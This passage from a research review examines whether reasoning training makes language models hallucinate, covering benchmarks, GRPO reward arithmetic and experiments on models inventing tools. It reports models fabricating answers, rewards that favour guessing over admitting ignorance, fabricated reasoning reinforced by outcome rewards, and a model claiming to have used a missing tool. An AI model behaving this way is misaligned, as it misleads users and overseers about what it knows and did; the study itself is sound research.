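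One set of worlds consists of rooms on a grid, with 33 levels and 839 questions. Some questions ask only what is visible, such as how many blue balls there are. Causal questions ask what will happen next, for example which tiles a flood will have covered after several steps. Liu and colleagues ran two models at several thinking budgets, with these hallucination rates:

| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal |
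|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | Not tested | Not tested | 8.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5.5's overall rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with thinking at every budget, but the largest difference was 0.9 points. If the 839 questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points. The models answered many questions in more than one format, so there were more than 839 answers, but repeated answers to one question add less information than new questions would.

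With thinking turned on, Sonnet's hallucination rate rose by 4 to 7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that thinking text could cause errors when a model has to simulate events, because a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible intermediate states and rely on them instead of what it observed. GPT-5.5 doesn't show this pattern, so the increase isn't a general property of thinking.

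On the other two parts of the benchmark, thinking usually helped, sometimes enormously. One part asks about chess positions, and the other about long records of commands that a software agent typed into a Linux terminal. These are the overall hallucination rates:

| Test | Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9% | 22.4% |
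| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 3.4–5.9% |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 13.8–19.7% |

These gains are so large partly because of the test's token limits. By default, Liu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 for thinking. Some of the chess questions require a model to follow as many as 88 moves without seeing the board, and 256 tokens leave little room for that. A model without thinking might have done much better with more room to work through the moves in its answer.

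The terminal test also includes about 100 questions where the correct answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of these wrong without thinking and between 15.7% and 23.1% with it. Sonnet got 41.3% wrong without thinking and between 35.6% and 38.5% with it. Sonnet's improvement at every thinking budget doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning interferes with abstention, but with so few questions, all of these changes are within the margin of error.

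HalluWorld can't test for R1's habit of adding helpful background, because models must reply with a number, a colour or a yes, which leaves no room for an added detail like "South Korean". Its results concern misreading and faulty inference, where thinking seems to do more good than harm.

### How thinking helps a model remember

Thinking can help a model recall a fact it learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates.

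They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A question with 10 correct answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of about 42%.

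Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with *k*. On the SimpleQA questions, Qwen3-32B nearly doubled its score at some values of *k*. So thinking led the models to correct answers that they almost never gave without it, even in 100 attempts, as well as making their likeliest answers more likely.

Most of these questions involve a single fact, so there is little to work out step by step. To find out how thinking affected the answers, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. In a related calculation, accuracy with ordinary thinking was 27.9% and 56.9%, respectively. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length of the filler mattered.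 They infer that the model uses the extra tokens for computation that doesn't depend on the tokens' content. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit declined once the filler exceeded 2,048 tokens.

The content of the thinking text helped too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from it, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@*k*. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, Gemini named the wrong ruler without thinking. It answered correctly when given its own list of the kings, even with the statement identifying the tenth removed.

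A model that prompts itself with facts can also mislead itself with false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the thinking text by running Gemini 2.5 Flash again with web search turned on, and compared reasoning in which every fact was true with reasoning that contained at least one false fact:

| Questions | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers when a fact was false |
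|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, corrected | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared different attempts at the same question. The difference persisted but was smaller, with fitted slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no difference. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model already heading for a wrong answer may produce false facts that fit it.

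Thinking text can therefore carry errors into an answer, but on average it made these models more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues count correct answers without separating wrong ones from abstentions, so their results don't show whether the models also made fewer false statements.

Thinking helps much less when the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that thinking let models optimized for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of those they hadn't stored. Gekhman co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. If the finding holds, thinking longer about an unfamiliar subject will rarely produce the right answer, and the number of false statements will depend on whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

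### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms to make more than 60,000 plausible fake ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

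The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model doesn't abstain, because any specific information about an invented thing is a fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was an abstention. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Jung and Gonen tested reasoning models on 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented names. Asked what an invented term meant, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fabricated an answer 67.0% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did so 54.8% of the time at low effort. The rate was 10.9% for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B and 26.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-OSS-20B fabricated an answer 4.1% of the time when asked whether a term existed, but 72.7% of the time when asked where it came from.

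One study concludes that reasoning models hallucinate more, but its comparison can't show that reasoning training is the cause, because it includes no chat model built on the same base as either reasoning model. The models also differ in size. Qwen3-32B fabricated more often than Qwen3-14B on every type of question, so comparing a 32B reasoning model with a 7B chat model mixes the effects of size and reasoning training. Some chat models also did worse than the reasoning models, including Gemma 3 12B, which invented a meaning for 87.3% of the terms.

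Jung and Gonen also ran GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and found lower rates than at low effort, which seems to show that more thinking doesn't increase fabrication. However, many of the medium-effort runs reached the token limit before giving an answer, and the rates cover only the runs that finished. The last column below gives the range of possible rates over all questions. Its lower end assumes that no unfinished run would have fabricated an answer, and its upper end that every one would have:

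| Question | Low effort | Medium effort, finished runs | Share of medium runs that finished | Medium effort, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: existence | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Terms: meaning | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% | 33.0–52.5% |
| Terms: date | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% | 15.6–64.5% |
| Terms: place | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 10.8–86.2% |
| Names: existence | 4.7% | 3.9% | 95.6% | 3.8–8.2% |
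| Names: meaning | 61.5% | 57.7% | 59.5% | 34.3–74.8% |
| Names: date | 56.2% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 18.3–70.2% |
| Names: place | 80.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 34.8–83.3% |

The whole range is below the low-effort rate only for the meaning of terms, and even there the upper end is just 2.3 points lower. The model probably fabricated less often at medium effort, but partly because it got stuck, and a user who receives no answer isn't much better off than one who receives an abstention after a long wait. So few runs finished at high effort that Jung and Gonen left out the results.

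They suggest that thinking helps a model recall facts, as Gekhman and colleagues found. That can't be the full explanation, because there is nothing to recall about an invented term. Thinking might instead help the model notice that it recalls nothing, but neither paper tests this.

### How much this leaves to post-training

The transplant is the strongest evidence that post-training caused R1's unfaithful summaries, because it is the only one of these experiments that involves R1. The results for Claude, GPT-5 and o4-mini show that thinking doesn't have to make a model's summaries less faithful, but those models were trained differently, so R1's thinking could still have made its summaries worse. Post-training is the more likely explanation for the gap on Vectara's leaderboard. The main alternative is that the errors come from R1's weights combined with its own thinking text, a combination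 that remains untested.

The two causes are also hard to separate completely. A model learns how to think during post-training, so a weakness in its thinking text can come from its training. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and a similar set of questions. The models reasoned best about facts only when a prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for maths or code. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers improved models' recall of facts.

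On questions answered from memory, thinking at answer time matters more than training. Turning it on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 7 points on the SimpleQA questions. R1's lead over V3 on the original SimpleQA was smaller, at 4.7 points in Yao and colleagues' test and 5.2 in DeepSeek's. Thinking could therefore account for R1's whole lead, even if post-training added nothing to its knowledge or slightly damaged it. Likewise, a reasoning model that answers fewer questions correctly than its chat counterpart may have lost more knowledge in post-training than the gap in scores suggests, since thinking should have raised its score.

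Even if post-training caused the hallucinations in R1's summaries, these experiments don't show which part of it did. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on written-out reasoning, rewarded it for correct final answers, and later rewarded it for responses that V3 rated more helpful. Any of these steps could have led R1 to include the detail that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean. Vectara suggested only that R1's particular training protocol might be the cause.

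## Why might outcome rewards teach a model to guess?

Of all the steps in R1's post-training, the outcome reward has the most developed argument for why it might increase hallucination. A model that earns a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise gains nothing by saying it doesn't know, so training may teach it to guess confidently. Parts of this argument are sound, but others rest on assumptions that may not hold for R1.

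### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing never lowers the expected score compared with leaving a blank. OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains.

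Kalai and colleagues also prove this in a general form, assuming that at least one response other than an abstention would earn the point, though the model may not know which. The chances of earning the point then add up to at least 1 across all non-abstaining responses, so at least one of them has a chance above zero and beats abstaining. The assumption fails for questions like Jung and Gonen's about invented terms, where no specific answer is correct.

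OpenAI shows how accuracy-only scoring affects rankings by comparing two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, though its system card had listed 20% correct and 79% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

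Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks rather than training rewards. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gives partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which tends to favor models that guess. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. An outcome reward is a more direct cause, because training uses the score to update the model's parameters.

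This incentive isn't limited to reasoning models, though. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek also used outcome rewards to train V3. These rewards can therefore explain why R1 does worse than V3 on some tests only if R1 received more of this training or the training affected it more.

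Kalai and colleagues trace the false guesses back to pretraining. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are usually small after pretraining. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

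V3 and R1 start from the same base model, so pretraining gave them the same tendency to produce false birthdays. Post-training can make a model withhold doubtful answers or state them more readily.

### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

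*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which reduces to *p* > *t*. The best policy is therefore to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. The 2025 paper lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Ordinary accuracy has *t* = 0, so answering is the best policy however small the chance of being right.

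Giving credit for abstention has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, answering gives a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds *t*.

The threshold describes an ideal test-taker who knows the rule, and real models may not behave that way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four reasoning models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning any scoring rule and then with the rule written into the prompt. The table shows their results for a threshold of 50%. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores and may be off by a point:

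| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Abstained, no rule stated | Score with penalty of 1, no rule stated | Score with penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored better when the prompt stated the rule, so they have some ability to hold back doubtful answers and don't fully use it by default. The ability is limited. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

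Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when no penalty was mentioned. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to eliminate abstention, although Anthropic may have used other training to preserve it. The experiment includes no chat models, so it can't show whether outcome rewards made any of the four models more likely to guess.

### One group of eight answers

A model in reinforcement learning doesn't have to know the scoring rule. Training makes some of its responses more probable and others less, and an example shows how this affects abstention under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method DeepSeek used for R1. Suppose a model answers a hard factual question eight times, with one lucky right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. These are the rewards and the resulting advantages, which measure each response against the group's average:

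| Response | Number | Reward, wrong = 0 | Advantage | Reward, wrong = −1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |

If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Training then makes the right answer more probable and discourages abstentions exactly as strongly as wrong answers. If wrong answers earn −1 and abstentions still earn 0, the average falls to −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Abstentions are now better than average, so training encourages them.

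Under the 1 and 0 rewards, the advantages of the six attempted answers add up to +0.76 and those of the two abstentions to −0.76, so overall the group pushes the model towards attempting an answer. With the penalty, the totals are −1.41 for attempts and +1.41 for abstentions, which pushes it towards abstaining. The direction reverses at a penalty of 0.2, where the reward for the one right answer equals the total penalty for the five wrong ones. This agrees with the threshold rule, since one attempt in six was right and *t*/(1 − *t*) is 0.2 when *t* is one sixth.

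DeepSeek's format reward wouldn't change these numbers if all eight responses had the required format, because GRPO subtracts whatever they have in common.

The argument depends on the lucky answer. If the group had contained two abstentions and six wrong answers, the 1 and 0 scheme would have given every response the same reward, and GRPO would not have favoured any of them. A penalty for wrong answers would still have favoured the abstentions, at +1.73 against −0.58 for the wrong answers. Outcome rewards therefore discourage abstention only on questions where a guess sometimes succeeds.

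How often that happens depends on the type of question. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Sixteen random guesses at a birthday would include a correct one about 4% of the time, so the model would usually learn nothing from them. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include a correct one 99% of the time. Training on multiple-choice questions would therefore reward blind guessing far more often than training on problems with long numerical answers.

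The GRPO objective also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty could slow a drift towards guessing, but it wouldn't stop one that continued over thousands of steps.

GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model invents a theorem halfway through its thinking text and still reaches the right number, training makes the invented theorem more probable along with the rest of the response. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that a valid proof and a fabricated argument are equivalent to a checker that looks only at the result. They conclude that rewards based only on the result encourage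 models to guess answers and fabricate reasoning.

This concern is reasonable, but false steps often lead to wrong answers, and GRPO then makes those steps less likely. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly less often when its thinking text contained a false fact. Outcome rewards should therefore tend to discourage false statements that affect the answer and have little effect on those that don't.

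### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng base their argument on the mathematics of training rather than on the scoring rule. They identify three effects of a reward of 1 or 0 and claim that together these explain why reasoning models hallucinate. They do not mention abstention in any of their theorems.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sampled response produces an update equal to its reward times the direction that would make the response more probable. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the update from a right answer has size *g*, the variance of the update is about *p*(1 − *p*)*g*². Li and Ng say this variance is extremely high when *p* is small, which would make training unstable.

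Their own formula gives the opposite result. Setting *g* to 1:

| Chance of a right answer | Average update | Variance | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |

The variance of the updates shrinks as right answers become rarer, though it grows relative to the average update, as Li and Ng acknowledge in their proof. This makes learning slow and erratic on hard questions, but noise alone doesn't favour a false answer over an abstention.

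In GRPO, the rarer right answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. In a group of 16, each right answer has an advantage of +1.0 if half the responses are right, but +3.9 if it is the only one. A single right answer among 16 is also more likely to be luck than one of eight. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces the responses that are most likely to be lucky guesses. This partly supports the worry about guessing, and supports it better than the variance formula does.

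The entropy of a model's output measures how widely it spreads its probability over different responses. Li and Ng claim that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to find rewarded answers, and that this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof assumes that every unexplored response has at least a small fixed probability. This does imply a minimum entropy, but it means the proof assumes the exploration that the theorem is meant to derive.

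The reward doesn't enforce such a minimum. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the highest expected reward with an entropy of zero. High entropy also doesn't imply that an answer is false, since a model can spread its probability over several wordings of a true answer or of "I don't know".

**Confident wrong answers.** Li and Ng also show that a model which gives the same wrong answer every time has reached a stationary point, where training stops changing it. It never samples the correct answer, so it never earns a reward. Outcome rewards therefore can't correct an error that the model always makes.

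The theorem doesn't show that training makes a model certain of a falsehood. When a model trains on a question, the simple updates only make right answers to it more probable, and GRPO also makes wrong answers less probable whenever the group contains a right one. So a model that is certain of a wrong answer must either have been nearly certain of it before training began or have changed because of training on other questions. In the first case, the error came from the base model, which V3 shares.

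A model that always abstains on a question is also at a stationary point. It earns 0 every time and never samples a lucky guess that would earn more. By the reasoning Li and Ng apply to confident errors, outcome rewards would not change its behavior on that question. They can train away abstention in this way only if the model already guesses sometimes.

The claims about entropy and about confident errors also describe opposite problems, too much randomness and too little. Both could occur in the same model on different questions, but Li and Ng don't say when to expect which. Their theorems don't establish whether outcome rewards increase hallucination, which controlled training runs can test more directly.

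### Maths problems have answers

The argument about guessing concerns questions that a model can't answer, but DeepSeek applied outcome rewards to maths, coding and logic problems, which a capable model can often solve. The reward is meant to discourage giving up on such problems. It would cause false statements about people or dates only if the habit of always answering carried over to questions about facts the model doesn't know.

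A habit of guessing learned on maths problems could plausibly transfer to other questions. To earn the reward on a maths problem, a model had to present its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so a response that ended without a definite answer earned nothing for accuracy. After thousands of training steps, a model might learn to give a definite answer to every question.

However, reinforcement learning can only discourage behaviour that appears in the samples. If a model almost never abstains on maths problems, training on them has few abstentions to discourage, so it might not change the model's willingness to say "I don't know" about an obscure musician.

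DeepSeek's results at each stage of R1's training give some indirect evidence. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, and ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests:

| Model | Training | SimpleQA, correct | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 30.3% | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 17.8% | 71.7 | 77.0 |
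| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 28.2% | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning of V3-Base on 800,000 examples | 24.9% | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Further reinforcement learning, with preference rewards at the end | 30.1% | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek trained the model on problems with checkable answers. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 10.4 points, so this training affected how it answered factual questions.

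The rise could have come from more guessing, better recall or both. If it came only from attempting more questions, and the model got 30% of the additional ones right, the model would have needed to attempt about another 35% of the test. That is possible if Dev1 abstained often. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking longer can also help a model recall facts, which could explain the rise without any increase in guessing. DeepSeek gives only the share of correct answers, so we can't separate the two effects from its figures. A developer who watched only this score would see an improvement either way, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

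### A true detail is not a failed abstention

An incentive to guess also doesn't explain the benign additions, the most common kind in R1's summaries, because a model that answered only when it was 90% sure could still have added that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean.

A model asked for a fact it doesn't know can guess or abstain, but a model asked for a summary has the facts in front of it and can leave out a detail without refusing the task. V3 and R1 never refused, so abstention can't explain the gap between them.

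The argument applies only loosely to doubtful details added to a summary. Kalai and colleagues point out that binary grading gives no credit for omitting such details, and R1's addition of "COVID-19" was a kind of guess. But an outcome reward on maths problems doesn't reward extra background in a summary. If outcome rewards caused these additions, they must have done so indirectly, for example by training a model to draw on everything it knows when it writes an answer. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Li and Ng describe such a mechanism.

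### Weaker instruction-following

A simpler explanation is that R1 follows instructions less strictly than V3 and so ignored Vectara's instruction to stick to the passage. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored only 46.6 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, which had little skill at following instructions, so it would be wrong to say that R1 forgot this skill. QwQ-32B-Preview could have forgotten how to follow instructions if Qwen trained it from the finished chat model, as its model card may imply.

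The stages of R1's training also don't show outcome rewards weakening this skill. The IF-Eval score barely changed from Dev1 to Dev2, from 71.7 to 72.0, then rose to 83.3 in the final model. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. A model could do well on it and still add a true adjective to a summary, so these scores don't rule out this explanation for Vectara's results.

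### Rewards for helpful detail

R1's additions look more like attempts to help than guesses, which suggests that they came from the preference rewards in the last stage of its training. V3 supplied the judgements behind the helpfulness reward, and if V3 rated answers higher when they included background, R1 would have learned to add it. R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that stage, so it did learn to write answers that a language model judge rated higher.

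*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a model learns to produce detailed fabrications if such a reward favours length and confidence over accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise list verbosity and an authoritative tone among the features that preference-trained models exaggerate.

Response length is unlikely to explain R1's hallucinations. DeepSeek chose pairs of responses so that the preferred and rejected ones were of similar length overall, and R1's summaries on the leaderboard were shorter than V3's. The pairs could still have reflected a preference for background information, since an extra adjective adds hardly any length.

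There are also reasons for doubt. DeepSeek trained V3 with a reward model too, and V3 added much less to its summaries than R1 did. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect of a preference reward must depend on what the judge prefers, and a judge that compares answers to open-ended requests may never have to decide whether an answer should stick to a source. Running Vectara's test on Dev3 and the final R1 would show whether the additions appeared during this last stage, although that stage also included more training with outcome rewards.

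### Learning from another model's answers

Fine-tuning on model-generated examples could increase hallucinations without any reinforcement learning. A small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one learns to state facts that it doesn't know. This may teach it to give details confidently whether or not it has stored them. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

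This fits the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, some of which lost a lot of accuracy on factual questions. It fits R1 less well, because most of R1's fine-tuning examples came from an earlier version of R1, so the facts in them should mostly have been familiar to V3-Base.

DeepSeek's choice of those examples matters more, because it kept only correct responses and so threw out both wrong answers and abstentions. In the remaining examples, every maths problem gets a confident answer. Selecting examples by their final answers favours the same behaviour as an outcome reward, so a distilled model can learn to always answer without receiving a reward itself.

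## What happens when only the reward is changed?

Neither the mathematics of outcome rewards nor the comparisons of released models settle whether such rewards increase hallucination. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as disputed, citing conflicting results from Yao and colleagues and from Li and Ng.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, then compare the copies. Comparing V3 and R1 isn't a direct test because DeepSeek changed both the data and the rewards. Several research groups have run direct tests on much smaller models, but most started from a finished chat model, whereas DeepSeek started R1 from a base model.

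### Invented tools

Language models can use tools, which are outside software such as a weather service, by writing a command that a program then runs. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. They trained it on SynTool, a set of artificial problems that each come with tools and a known answer. The reward depended only on the outcome of the task.

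They then measured how often the model claimed to use a tool it didn't have. For each of 296 tools, they prepared two requests that no model could meet without that tool, and withheld it. The model had no tools in one test and a single irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest response is to admit that the tool is missing. Even before this training, the chat model sometimes failed to do so. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool, it claimed to have done so and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if it claimed or used the missing tool, made up a replacement, or answered the question anyway.

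Yin and colleagues ran GRPO on SynTool twice, with the same data, reward and settings. The model wrote thinking text before calling a tool in one run but not in the other. They also tried two repairs on the thinking model. One added an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable than the rejected one. The preferred responses admitted that a tool was missing, or used the tool correctly when it was available.

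| Model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without thinking text | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with thinking text | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| GRPO with thinking text, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| GRPO with thinking text, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

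Without thinking text, GRPO raised the two rates by 6.6 and 8.9 points, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. With thinking text, the rates rose by 55.4 and 45.3 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with reasoning more than with reinforcement learning in general.

The two runs also differ in how much the model learned, which weakens that conclusion. The thinking model doubled its score on SynTool, while the other gained only 0.06. Every SynTool problem comes with the tools it requires, so a model never earned a reward by saying that a tool was missing. A model that adapts better to such data will probably call tools more readily. In the table, a higher SynTool score always goes with higher hallucination rates, whether or not the model thinks. A fairer comparison would test the thinking model at the point when its score reached 0.28. Yin and colleagues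 saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, so this might need no further training.

The prompts have a similar effect. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt included an instruction to call functions to get the information, so the 100% rate partly reflects the model following instructions. In the test without tools, the prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, but the user's request named a tool as if it existed.

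A general loss of instruction-following doesn't explain the result. The thinking model's score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on a harder test of complex instructions. On an independent test of tool use, its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

In the experiment most relevant to R1, Yin and colleagues trained the same chat model without tools, using GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. As its maths improved, it hallucinated tools more often in both tests. This is direct evidence that a habit learned on checkable maths can carry over to requests the model can't meet, as the incentive argument requires. They plot the increase as curves but don't give a table of rates, and they ran no version of the maths training without thinking text or with a different reward. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the outcome reward from that of the rest of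 the training.

To look for the cause, they also compared the model's internal activations before and after training, using a similarity measure where 1 means identical. After the maths training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for maths questions but fell below 0.75 in some layers for requests that need tools. This would fit the idea that the training harmed the model's handling of tools as a side effect. But after the SynTool training, which raised hallucination far more, similarity fell to about 0.87 for both kinds of question. So a large shift in how the model processes tool requests doesn't seem necessary for it to invent tools.

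R1 itself did worse than V3 in these tests. With no tools, R1 hallucinated on 17.6% of requests and V3 on 10.8%. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 42.6% and 33.8%. Both gaps are slightly larger than their margins of error, 5.6 and 7.8 points. R1 was also the judge and may have favoured its own outputs, so the true gaps may be a little larger. Yin and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Thinking raised the hallucination rate in all four comparisons, but only the rise from 36.2% to 56.8%, for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool, exceeds its margin of error.

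### Correct answers with weaker evidence

A model can also keep answering correctly while its justifications get worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. Before its final answer, the model writes a short summary in which each claim should cite a document it found.

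The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 38,000 worked examples written by stronger models, all with correct answers and claims that the documents mostly supported. It then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with several different rewards and measured each version's accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions. On 800 of these questions, GPT-5.5 also judged the summaries, counting a claim as fabricated if it cited nothing or if no document it cited supported it. A completeness score from 0 to 100 measures how much each summary overlaps with the claims that three doctors thought it should contain.

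| Reward during GRPO | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Completeness |
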